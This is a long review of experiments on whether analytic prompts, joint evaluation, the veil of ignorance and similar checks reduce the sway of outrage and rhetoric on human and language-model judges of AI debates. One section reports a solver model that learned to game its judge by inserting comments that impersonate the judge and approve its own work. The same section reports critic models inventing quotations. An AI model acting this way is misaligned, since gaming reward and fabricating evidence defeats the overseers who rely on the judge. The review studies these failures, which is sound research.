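A judge who expects to explain her verdict still has to work out which considerations matter, and a cost-benefit prompt directs her to the consequences of each option. Related exercises have changed people's moral choices in experiments, though the experimenters didn't first make anyone angry. Some also seem to favour one kind of moral view, so a designer who adds such an exercise to a judge's brief may be taking sides.

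### Sunstein's argument for listing consequences

Economists usually defend cost-benefit analysis as a way to avoid waste. Sunstein, in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defends it as a way to correct predictable errors in thinking. Among these errors he includes intense emotional reactions, looking at cases in isolation, and having the benefits of a measure "on screen" while its costs are out of sight. Applied to an angry judge, the argument needs four premises:

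1. Anger fixes her attention on some effects and hides others.
2. The hidden effects bear on the right verdict.
3. When asked, she can list those effects and estimate them reasonably well.
4. Once she has the list, she uses it.

There is some evidence that anger narrows attention. In Lerner and colleagues' accountability experiment, angry people used fewer of the available cues when assigning blame. But in a debate, the opponent has usually described the other effects already, so a list of effects may add little unless the judge skimmed that speech or both sides left something out.

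Whether the hidden effects matter depends on the case. If a clinic forged its donors' consent forms, a judge who overlooks the money it saved on paperwork hasn't made a mistake.

It is more doubtful that an angry judge can estimate effects well. Governments that use cost-benefit analysis for regulation have staff with data and time. A judge filling in a form alone may still be furious, and may put the chance of harm to poor donors at 90% because of it.

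Someone who responds to a cost-benefit prompt may conclude that a reform would do more good than harm and still vote against it. Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, asked people about hypothetical reforms that involved coercion, such as prohibitive laws. Some people said they wouldn't support a reform even though they acknowledged that it would improve matters. They said it would harm some group, take away a choice people ought to have, or distribute costs and benefits unfairly. These can be good reasons, but a prompt that only asks about overall benefits won't change the verdict of someone who holds them.

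Even if all four premises are true, they support listing the costs and benefits, not adding them up. A judge who has forgotten the patients waiting for kidneys needs to be reminded of them, but that doesn't mean she needs a formula for converting their lives and the donors' dignity into the same unit.

### A safety rule, before and after the table

Suppose two systems debate whether a city's transport authority should fit every bus with equipment that puts out engine fires. The equipment would cost $40 million a year and prevent an average of two deaths a year, or $20 million per life saved. The system arguing for the equipment tells the judge about a nine-year-old girl who died in a bus fire last spring. It says the authority knew how to save her, but the accountants looked up the price of a child and decided she cost too much. The judge is furious and rules in favour of the equipment.

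Now suppose she fills in a table before deciding, using only facts that both sides accept.

| Option | Effect in an average year | Who is affected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the equipment | Two fewer deaths in bus fires | Passengers | Almost certain |
| Don't fit it | The authority builds safer road crossings, and ten fewer people die | Pedestrians | 30% |
| Don't fit it | The authority cuts fares instead | Passengers | 70% |
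| Don't fit it | The authority breaks a promise it made to the girl's parents | The parents | Certain |

The crossings would save 0.3 × 10 = 3 lives a year on average, compared with two for the fire equipment. If she counts only deaths, she should rule against the equipment whenever the chance of getting the crossings is above 20%. The speech gave her no reason to think about that chance. If she puts it at 10%, because the authority has shelved such plans before, the crossings would save only one life a year on average, fewer than the equipment.

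She might change her verdict even if outrage didn't drive the first one, because the table included the crossings, which the speech had omitted. An angry speech about dead pedestrians might have changed her mind just as readily. An experimenter should therefore compare the table with a calm speech containing the same four facts. If both lead to the same verdicts, the table format made no difference.

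### Looking for exceptions to absolute values

A list of benefits is of little use to someone who thinks no benefit could justify an act, a belief psychologists call a protected value. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people hold such values as firmly as they claim.

In the first of seven experiments, an interviewer read a list of 13 actions to 50 students. The list included buying clothes from a manufacturer that employs young children, and doctors removing dying patients' organs without their consent. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had rejected in this way. They could do so about half the time. For the organ removal, 59% of those who had objected absolutely could think of such benefits.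 But the students withdrew only about 10% of their absolute judgments.

The fourth experiment gives the clearest evidence that the exercise changes minds. It had 63 participants, and some of them looked for exceptions to only half of the values on the list. The share of "never acceptable" answers fell from 48% to 34% for those values but barely changed for the other half, from 46% to 47%, so people didn't apply the exercise to values they hadn't been asked about. Looking for exceptions also made people slightly more willing to cause a harm that would prevent a larger one, though the evidence for this was weaker.

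In another experiment, with 44 participants and a wider choice of answers, the share of values that people treated as absolute fell from 57% to 54%, which could be due to chance. People stopped treating 40% of values as absolute when they found an exception, compared with 5% when they found none. But they also began to treat some values that nobody had challenged as absolute.

People's answers also softened when the harm was unlikely. In an experiment on genetically engineered wheat, participants judged many combinations of benefit and harm. Even in cases where they had rejected any harm at all, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. When two absolute values conflicted because a president had to cut one of two programmes, people mostly thought it wasn't immoral to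 cut either.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". But the experiments were small, and the instructions in the fourth suggested that people could probably think of exceptions if they tried, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Child labour is more likely to provoke outrage than a trolley dilemma, but the participants had not just been stirred up by, for example, a speech about a particular child.

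The exercise is also one-sided. Participants looked for benefits that would justify breaking a rule, but never for rules that should hold despite the benefits. In the kidney debate, it would challenge only a judge who opposes payment. In a balanced version, a judge who supports payment would also have to answer, "Is there anything you would still forbid even if it saved more lives?" She might answer that doctors shouldn't take organs from dying patients without their consent. She would then have to explain why consent matters in that case but a poor donor's doubtful consent to selling a kidney doesn't matter.

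### Judging two cases together

Having people judge two cases at once, which psychologists call joint evaluation, can also bring neglected considerations into view and reverse preferences. When people consider one job offer at a time, they tend to prefer a job that pays them and similar candidates $75,000 each to one that pays them $85,000 and the others $95,000. When they see both offers together, they tend to prefer the $85,000 job. Earlier research also found that joint evaluation reduces the effect of emotion on decisions, so it might help people who are judging a case while outraged.

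In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and two co-authors (2017) compared how people respond to two moral dilemmas separately and together. In their first experiment, 300 people recruited online read about runaway boxcars. One group could divert a boxcar away from three workmen onto a track where it would kill one. A second group could flip a switch that dropped a large man through a trapdoor, so that his body stopped a boxcar before it hit five workmen. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to flip only one switch, or neither.

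| | Drop the man, save five | Divert the boxcar, save three | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the trapdoor | 41% | | 59% |
| Saw only the side track | | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Saw both | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |
| Expected for both, if nobody's views changed | 41% | 34.5% | 24.5% |

Support for diverting the boxcar fell from 75.5% to 18.1%, but that exaggerates the change because people who saw both cases had an extra option. The last row adjusts for this using simple arithmetic and is not a result from the paper. It assumes that everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar if that were the only choice, but would rather save five people than three. On that assumption, seeing both cases moved about 16% of people away from diverting, and roughly three-quarters of the change went to doing nothing.

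The second experiment produced a similar pattern, whether people were asked what they would do or what they should do. After learning that their first choice was no longer available, 37 of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing preferred to drop the man and 20 preferred to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, 330 participants rated diverting more moral than dropping when they saw only one case (6.0 against 5.0 on a scale up to 10), but slightly favoured dropping when they compared the two directly.

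Barak-Corren and Bazerman explain that joint evaluation makes people look for a principle they can easily state, such as "save the most lives" or "never do harm". It is harder to explain why killing someone as a side effect is better than killing them as a means, although that distinction seems to guide people when they see only one case. Joint evaluation therefore pushed some people towards a strict rule against harm, rather than simply making people count lives.

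A designer could apply this to the kidney debate by having the judge also consider whether companies may pay poor volunteers to take part in risky drug trials. If she accepts paid trials but rejects kidney sales, she needs a reason to treat them differently. She might find one, or she might come to accept both or oppose both. But the choice of companion case can also influence her. Comparing kidneys with drug trials suggests that payment is normal, while comparing them with votes suggests that some things should never be for sale.

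### Deciding without knowing who one would be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman turned this into an exercise for individual dilemmas and tested it in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, 2019).

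Suppose someone in a case like the footbridge dilemma has an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives are at stake. Her chance of surviving is five in six if the bystander pushes the stranger and one in six if he does nothing. If she cares only about surviving, she will want him to push.

In the experiments, people who first reasoned behind the veil later made choices that favoured the greater good. They did so in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy choice on self-driving cars, and a real donation to a more or less effective charity. Huang and colleagues report that the effects depended on impartial thinking, and that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities or simply taking another person's perspective couldn't explain them.

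In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants which policy they would want for a ventilator shortage during the pandemic if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. This shifted preferences towards saving younger patients in a preregistered study with 414 people and a replication with 1,276. Older participants, who had opposed giving priority to the young, came to favour it.

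This evidence is better than most of the research on analytic prompts because the samples were large and the result held up in a second sample, though several of the same researchers ran both sets of experiments. But the ventilator studies corrected people's bias towards themselves. A debate judge who will never need or sell a kidney doesn't have that bias, and nobody has shown that the veil weakens the influence of anger.

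It is also unclear whether the veil is neutral. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best results. The argument has some force, since an impartial procedure shouldn't reward prejudice. But critics can reply that the exercise leaves out much of what consequentialism's opponents care about. From behind the veil, pushing a man to his death and diverting a trolley towards him offer the same odds of survival, so someone told to think about her own odds has no reason to notice the difference between them.

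Other versions of the veil may lead to different verdicts. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey on rationing intensive care for newborns, points out that people often take the veil to favour whoever is worst off, and that philosophers disagree about which health care policy it would lead to. In the kidney debate, it isn't obvious who is worst off. It could be the patient who will die without a transplant, or the donor so poor that she can't afford to refuse the money.

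A designer could use the veil of ignorance before any case comes up. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* discusses a proposal to choose general principles for AI behind the veil, instead of judging its decisions one by one. Before any speech has made them angry, people might similarly agree on how debate judges should weigh risks to the poor against lives saved. They would still have to agree on which version of the veil to use.

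### Lost sympathy and hostility to calculation

Analysis may also make people care less without improving their judgment. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that analytic prompts reduced people's sympathy for an identified victim, such as a particular hungry child, but didn't increase their sympathy for victims described only by statistics. If a prompt had this effect on a debate judge, she would care less about the girl who died in the bus fire and no more about the pedestrians.

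When Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated part of this research with a large sample, they didn't reproduce the original pattern. Their participants showed no clear preference for the identified victim, so there was no extra sympathy for the prompts to remove. This line of research therefore gives little support to the fear that analysis makes people callous, but the failed replication isn't evidence that analytic prompts help.

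Another problem is that many people resent calculations about lives. Viscusi (2000) found that mock jurors were harsher on firms that had carried out a cost-benefit analysis of a risk than on firms that hadn't. Although one would normally want firms to study the dangers of their products, the jurors may have reasoned that a firm with an analysis knew about the danger and went ahead anyway, which can make it more blameworthy.

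In the bus debate, the system opposing the fire equipment has to mention the $20 million per life. This is its best argument, but it could make the judge angrier, and she might direct that anger at the system. A prompt that makes her calculate that figure herself could help by showing her that someone will be left to die whichever way she rules. It could also offend her so much that she leaves the table blank. That risk may be greater in the kidney debate, because people often refuse, on moral grounds, to consider the sale of body parts.

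People can also refuse to judge a decision by its consequences. Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman (2000) found that people were unwilling to base penalties on deterrence. This fits the earlier finding that people set the same punitive damages whether or not a firm was likely to get caught. Someone who thinks a penalty should match what the offender deserves has no reason to fill in a row on deterrence, and may find a prompt that requires one irrelevant.

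The way a designer presents the exercise might affect people's willingness to do it. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, an article on fairness in the pandemic, cites research that observers are highly suspicious of decision-makers who justify hard choices on utilitarian grounds, and that they accept uncomfortable compromises more readily when the reasons treat everyone as equals, as the veil of ignorance is meant to do. A judge might then be more willing to answer "What would you want if you could be any of these people?" than "Which option saves more lives per dollar?", even if both questions lead to the same verdict.

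### Does the prompt build in consequentialism?

The objection to calling cost-benefit prompts neutral is that they ask only for reasons about effects. Someone who thinks selling organs is wrong in itself may leave that belief out of the list, or replace it with a prediction about effects, such as that payment will make society more callous. Her opponent can then attack the prediction, although it was never her reason. Someone who supports organ sales because they would save patients can list that reason unchanged, so the prompt makes the case for sales look more complete.

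Some of the evidence above supports this worry. The veil exercise moved people towards the greater good, and the search for exceptions only ever weakened rules. Joint evaluation supports it only partly, because it also made some people refuse to do any harm. Simply thinking about reasons doesn't consistently make people more consequentialist either. In the experiments by Ng and colleagues, it made them more sensitive to norms.

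Consequentialist answers are also not a reliable sign of careful, impartial thought. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* challenges the link with impartiality. Someone may approve of pushing the stranger because harming people bothers him less than it bothers others. An experimenter who found more such answers after a cost-benefit prompt couldn't assume that the prompt had improved anyone's judgment.

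A defender of the prompt can reply that the table can include rights, promises and fairness. The table for the bus debate already includes a broken promise. The people who opposed coerced reforms in Baron and Jurney's research gave these kinds of reasons, so ordinary judges should be able to enter them. The other system could then answer the judge's real objection. For example, if the judge writes that payment violates the donors' rights, the other system can ask which right and whether a donor can waive it.

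The reply works when the reasons involved can outweigh one another. Most people think it is acceptable to break a promise to meet a friend if keeping it would mean letting someone drown, so a promise belongs in the table with other considerations.

A cost-benefit prompt works less well for someone who treats a right as a limit on what anyone may do. Suppose a surgeon could stop two colleagues from taking organs without consent, but only by taking one without consent himself. A table that counts violations would favour taking the organ, since one violation is fewer than two. Many people who believe in the right would say that the surgeon still mustn't do it, because he has to respect the right himself even if that means more violations overall.

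Some duties apply even when breaking them has no effects to list. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests say one shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase wouldn't affect the share price or anyone else's actions.

A designer could address this by asking a separate question before the table, such as "Is there a reason to rule out either option whatever its effects?" Outrage easily feels like an absolute objection, so an angry judge might use this question to skip the rest of the exercise. Asking her for a possible exception would test whether her objection is absolute, provided that the designer also asks judges who rely on the totals what they would still forbid even if the totals favored it.

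### What numbers leave out

The difficulty grows if the judge has to put a number on rights and promises. Suppose she measures everything in lives. The fire equipment saves two and the crossings save three on average, so the promise to the girl's parents changes the result if it is worth more than one life. She can't work out from the table whether it is worth half a life or two. If she is still angry, she can pick the number that gives the verdict she wanted, and the finished table will make that verdict look like the result of a calculation.

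Even people who aren't angry find such numbers hard to give. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews evidence that people often value a good by how important it seems and ignore how much of it there is. Their valuations also change with irrelevant facts, such as what the good costs or whether people or nature reduced it. Sometimes they reflect opinions about an action rather than its results. A judge may therefore rate "exploitation" at 9 out of 10 whether the policy exploits ten donors or ten thousand.

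A judge can't assign an ordinary number to a value she holds as absolute. If she gives it infinite weight, no other cost or benefit can affect her result, and if a panel averages its members' numbers, her answer alone decides the panel's result. If she gives it a finite weight, she implies that enough money or enough lives would outweigh it, which she may deny.

Recording a duty as a number also hides whom it is owed to. The girl's parents could release the authority from its promise, perhaps because they would rather it built the crossings. An informed donor might waive an objection that someone else makes on her behalf. A judge who has put the reason in words can see that it no longer applies once the parents or the donor agree, but if she has recorded it as "−1 life", she may keep subtracting it.

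One advantage of using numbers is that they make inconsistency easier to see. A judge who demands spending of $20 million per life saved on buses but rejects $2 million per life saved at road crossings should be able to explain the difference. She can get most of this benefit by using numbers for deaths, costs and probabilities and describing rights and promises in words.

An experimenter can test whether that version of the prompt is neutral by using two calmly worded debates in which consequences favour opposite kinds of policy. In the kidney debate, the lives saved are a reason to permit payment. In a debate on wood-burning stoves, they are a reason for a ban, and the main objection is people's right to heat their homes as they choose. Some judges get no prompt, some list only effects, and some list effects, rights and promises. If listing only effects moves verdicts towards both payment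 and the ban, the effects-only prompt favours consequences. If adding rights and promises removes the shift, the defender's reply has worked in practice.

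## What has been tested on the judges of AI debates?

Nearly all the evidence on the four checks comes from people playing bargaining games, deciding mock trials or rating headlines. Researchers have also run experiments on people and language models that judge AI debates. The results suggest that a debate can help a person reach the right answer, but rhetoric still sways some verdicts even when an opponent can reply. None of the experiments described here made debate judges angry and then tested a check on them, so they provide only indirect evidence about the four checks.

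### Rhetoric in detective debates

Liu and colleagues started with four detective stories about fairly minor crimes, such as the theft of a diamond necklace. Two language models debated each story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In three speeches, each side set out the facts, argued its accusation and answered its opponent. The rules let the debaters interpret the evidence but not invent any.

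The researchers then had one side's later speeches rewritten to use one of four devices: padding, professional-sounding jargon, faulty logic (such as a false dilemma), or anchoring, which here meant rearranging the argument so that an early point influenced how judges saw the rest. The side accusing the real culprit used the device in half of the rewritten debates, and the other side used it in the rest. A device that worked equally well for both sides would therefore make judges side more often with whoever used it, while leaving their overall accuracy about the same.

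With the four originals, there were 68 debates, and 369 people each judged one. On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would win half the time in the original debate would win about 59% of the time when it used a device.

The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for padding, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only about 74 people judged debates with each device, so we can't tell whether all four worked or which worked best.

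These were also hard cases. Judges named the real culprit only about half the time, which left a lot of room for rhetoric to influence their verdicts. Rhetoric might matter less when the evidence clearly favours one side.

Two features of the experiment resemble checks on hasty judgment. A countdown stopped judges from skipping past a speech, and they earned $0.50 on top of $4.50 for naming the real culprit. The devices shifted verdicts despite both. But every judge had the same countdown and bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether either reduced the shift. The countdown was also very mild. It assumed a reading speed of 600 words a minute, much faster than most people read, and totalled 61 to 83 seconds per debate.

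Liu and colleagues probably found a larger shift because they kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way. Jargon not tested in advance would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater in training also keeps what works, so the larger figure may be more relevant to AI debate.

### Noticing the device

Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed any bias in the speeches, but only after the verdicts, so that the question wouldn't influence them. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This might mean that people resist rhetoric once they notice it, so a warning could help. But someone who has just ruled against a side may also be quicker to call it biased, and asking after the verdict leaves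 both explanations open.

Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who focused on other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. This is encouraging for prompts that ask about specific evidence, but nobody assigned judges to focus on physical evidence, and some debates may have contained a stronger clue than others. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they didn't test this.

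Judges were also right more often when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The accuser spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and one pair may have been easier to solve.

Few of these judges probably felt outraged. None of the four devices was an appeal to outrage, and Liu and colleagues left out stories about serious crimes. Each side also had to score at least 27 out of 30 on a debating rubric that gave marks for respectful conduct, so a debater that called its opponent a monster might not have passed. The experiment shows that how debaters present an argument can change a verdict, but the 8.6 points are not an estimate of the effect of anger.

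### When judges already hold a view

A judge in the kidney debate may have opposed organ sales for years, and her anger may partly depend on that, whereas nobody starts a story about a missing briefcase with a position to defend.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 Americans with strong views on COVID-19, half of whom held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half of whom were sceptical. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after either following a debate between two AI systems or talking to a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 448 debates and 448 sessions with an adviser.

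| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges in the paper's summary is the gap between their final scores with a debate (71.1%) and with an adviser (55.9%). The debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while the adviser lowered it, which accounts for about half of the gap. Among sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

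The opposing debater seems to have protected judges who started out right. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. When an adviser contradicted a mainstream judge who was right, the judge kept the correct answer only 39.5% of the time.

The speeches were mostly calm, although the subject was heated. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the debaters' methods of persuasion. Both models identified conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, and rarely identified storytelling, encouragement of empathy or attempts to build rapport. So the experiment suggests that people can learn from a calm debate on a subject that divides them. It doesn't show whether they would learn as much if one side accused the other of causing deaths.

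*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Judges then chose between two more specific claims, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but it did not improve with a single adviser.

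The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of the study's five experiments, which had 507 participants between them. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than that. The group's score before the debate was also unusually low (the other experiments started at 50% to 52%), so some of the improvement may be a return to the average.

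The same study also has results on how to organise human judges. In one experiment, small groups discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Voting looked better than discussion. When the researchers combined individual answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges produced a similar gain. This fits the earlier evidence from mock juries that a panel should vote without talking first.

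In these experiments, judges who felt surer after the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An organiser might still be wary of weighting votes by confidence when a debate is inflammatory, because angry people tend to feel certain and the angriest judges could end up with the most influence.

### Research that confirms the first answer

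A judge who has time to check the facts may still look mainly for supporting evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their initial view, read an answer from the language model GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

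After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But they ended up with about 74% of answers correct, and they would have done just as well by accepting all of the model's answers, 75% of which were correct.

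Several participants said they became more confident that the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. This is a poor inference for someone who doesn't know where to look. A freelancer with no legal training can read about hearsay for 20 minutes without finding the exception that decides the case.

The model also gave half of the participants guidelines, in the form of questions to investigate. These brought no overall benefit, and in the first wave, participants who had them did worse. Where the model had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its guidelines would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people may have followed the guidelines mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

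This experiment had no opposing debater, who might have supplied the missing objection. In a smaller preliminary experiment, with 192 people and an older model, some participants saw an argument for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. But the two arguments didn't respond to each other, so this was a much weaker test than a full debate.

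A forced delay could backfire, because 20 minutes of work on a question can strengthen a mistaken first impression. In the kidney debate, a judge who is angry at the case for payment might spend the time searching for donors whom clinics had cheated. She would probably find some but learn little about how common they are. A prompt that gives her questions to investigate should include some whose answers could count against her first view, and the questions shouldn't all come from the system she is judging.

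### "Ignore persuasive language"

Designers can easily add a check to a language-model judge's instructions, and some judges' instructions already include a similar line.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker model that judged its answers. In the simplest version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge did not change during training.

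In every version, the judge had instructions to be objective and "Ignore persuasive language." When there was no critic, the solver still learned to manipulate the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic and approved its own work. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

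The line may still have helped. All the main experiments included it, so they can't show how quickly the solver would have fooled a judge without it. They do show that adding a critic helped a judge who already had the line. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining.

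The debaters also learned some unwanted habits. When Kenton and colleagues used a less capable judge, the critic invented quotations and put its claims in bold and capital letters. In a version that let the solver reply, the solver did much the same and used accusatory language about the critic. That language was the closest any of these experiments came to an appeal to outrage, and it appeared in training on mathematics problems, which are unlikely to provoke outrage. Kenton and colleagues don't report whether the accusations helped the solver win. The judge in that version paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it had heard both sides.

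Telling the debaters to behave better didn't work. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but by late in training it hardly ever conceded, just like a critic told to attack. Penalties were more effective. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length, but reducing the debaters' reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. If inflammatory language wins debates, asking debaters to avoid it will probably fail too.

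Other instructions give the judge specific criteria. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate policy questions. The judging criteria were whether each side quoted and answered its opponent's claims, how good its evidence was, whether its logic held, which arguments it left unanswered, and how the effects of each position compared. The last of these is close to a cost-benefit prompt. But the experiment studied how confident the debaters were of winning, so it doesn't show whether the criteria improved any verdicts.

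Models debating copies of themselves put their chance of winning at 64% on average before they had seen the other side's case, and at 75% by the end. When Prasad and Nguyen added a line telling them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57% as they heard more opposition. A one-line instruction to be calm might similarly make a judge's verdicts milder without stopping heated wording from shifting them.

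### What a pause means to a model

A forced delay can't work on a language model as it does on a person, because a model computes only while it is processing or producing text. If an organiser waits ten minutes after the last speech before asking for a verdict, the chance of each verdict is the same as if the organiser had asked the same question immediately. No anger fades during the wait, and the word "monstrous" is still in the text the model responds to.

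A delay can affect the verdict only if the model uses it to produce more reasoning. The organiser might require 500 words of analysis before the verdict, which gives the model more computation and lets the verdict depend on the analysis. Deleting the inflammatory passage, or starting a new session with a neutral summary, would be like taking a person's mind off the speech. Giving the model a puzzle to solve would only add irrelevant text.

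The order in which a judge gives its verdict and its reason also matters. Liu and colleagues asked their six model judges for the winning side, then a confidence rating, then a reason of up to 25 words. Unless a model reasons privately beforehand, it has already given its verdict when it writes the reason, so the reason can't change the verdict. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to think step by step before naming the winner.

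An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some evidence that reasoning helps judges. They made a less capable judge by switching off the model's private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With the same critic, this judge was much easier to mislead than the standard one. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly offset this, and the solver became almost as accurate as it did under the standard judge without a reply.

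However, a judge with more room to reason could solve the problem itself and check the answer, whatever the debaters said. Kenton and colleagues shortened the reasoning to prevent that. Longer reasoning might help much less in a debate about whether hospitals should pay kidney donors, because nobody can calculate the answer. The judge might also use the extra words to defend its first answer, as people sometimes do. None of these experiments compares short and long reasoning on a moral question.

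An instruction to reason doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of reasoning either. In the version without a critic, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. The judge and its instructions stayed the same, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. A designer who relies on reasoning as a check should track its length and quality during training.

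### Giving a model a point of view

To test self-distancing on a model, a designer could check whether a third-person instruction narrows the gap between the model's verdicts on heated and neutral versions of a debate. For example, the instruction could ask what an impartial reader would conclude instead of "What do you conclude?" It isn't clear whether a language model has a reaction to step back from, but the test doesn't depend on the answer.

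None of these experiments tried that, but two of them gave model judges a point of view, which made a large difference. Rahman and colleagues told a model to judge as a person with a given age, education, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters didn't know about this persona, the model was right after 77.3% of debates, compared with 69.8% when it had no persona. It's surprising that a model became more accurate by imitating people, half of whom were sceptics, and the result may depend on the model (GPT-4o) or the subject.

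In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers gave model judges a true or a false belief about the general subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was right after 93% of debates when it had a true belief, but after only 8% when it had a false one, which was slightly less often than before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly with a false belief, but debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20%.

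So a few sentences about viewpoint can affect a judge's verdict more than an entire debate, and the effect varies by model. A third-person instruction might have a large effect on one judge and none on another. It could also bias the judge toward a particular position on organ sales if the model associates that position with an "impartial reader."

### One model's weakness may not be another's

The same caution applies to rhetoric. Liu and colleagues report the verdicts of all six models they used to select the debates. For each model, 32 of the 64 rewritten debates gave a rhetorical device to the side the model had rejected in the original version. In a count of those cases, GPT-5.4 switched to that side in 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.

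These numbers aren't a fair measure of how easily rhetoric sways each model. The researchers kept rewriting each debate until it swayed at least one of the six, so the speeches may suit the models that were easiest to sway. Each model also gave only one verdict per debate, so some of the changes could be random. Still, a check that protects one model from padding or jargon may be unnecessary for another.

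Debate itself also makes some models more accurate judges and others less accurate. When the judges had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A designer who tested a check only on GPT-5.2 would learn little about the other two models.

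A panel of models might compensate for individual weaknesses, but only if the models differ. In panels of copies of a single model, judges who were in the minority after the debate often gave in during discussion. Those assigned a true belief abandoned the right answer more often (25.8% in panels of three) than those assigned a false belief adopted it (17.7%). In panels of different models the pattern was reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. If inflammatory wording sways one copy of a model, it will probably sway the others too, and discussion among them could make the error look like a consensus.

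### Outrage and a check in the same experiment

None of these experiments varies both how heated a debate's wording is and whether there is a check, for people or for models. Liu and colleagues varied the wording but gave every judge the same countdown and bonus. Recchia and colleagues varied the guidance that people received, but their participants weren't judging a debate and nobody was trying to make them angry. Kenton and colleagues' debaters began using accusatory language on their own, and the instruction to ignore persuasion was always present.

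Outrage may not work like the devices Liu and colleagues tested, so it would be risky to assume their results apply to it. Padding and jargon are easy to miss, and only 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the side that was using a device. A word like "monstrous" stands out. If noticing a device makes people discount it, heated language could shift verdicts less than jargon, or even backfire when a judge gets angry at the debater who used it. It could also shift verdicts more than jargon, because a judge who notices the word may agree with it.

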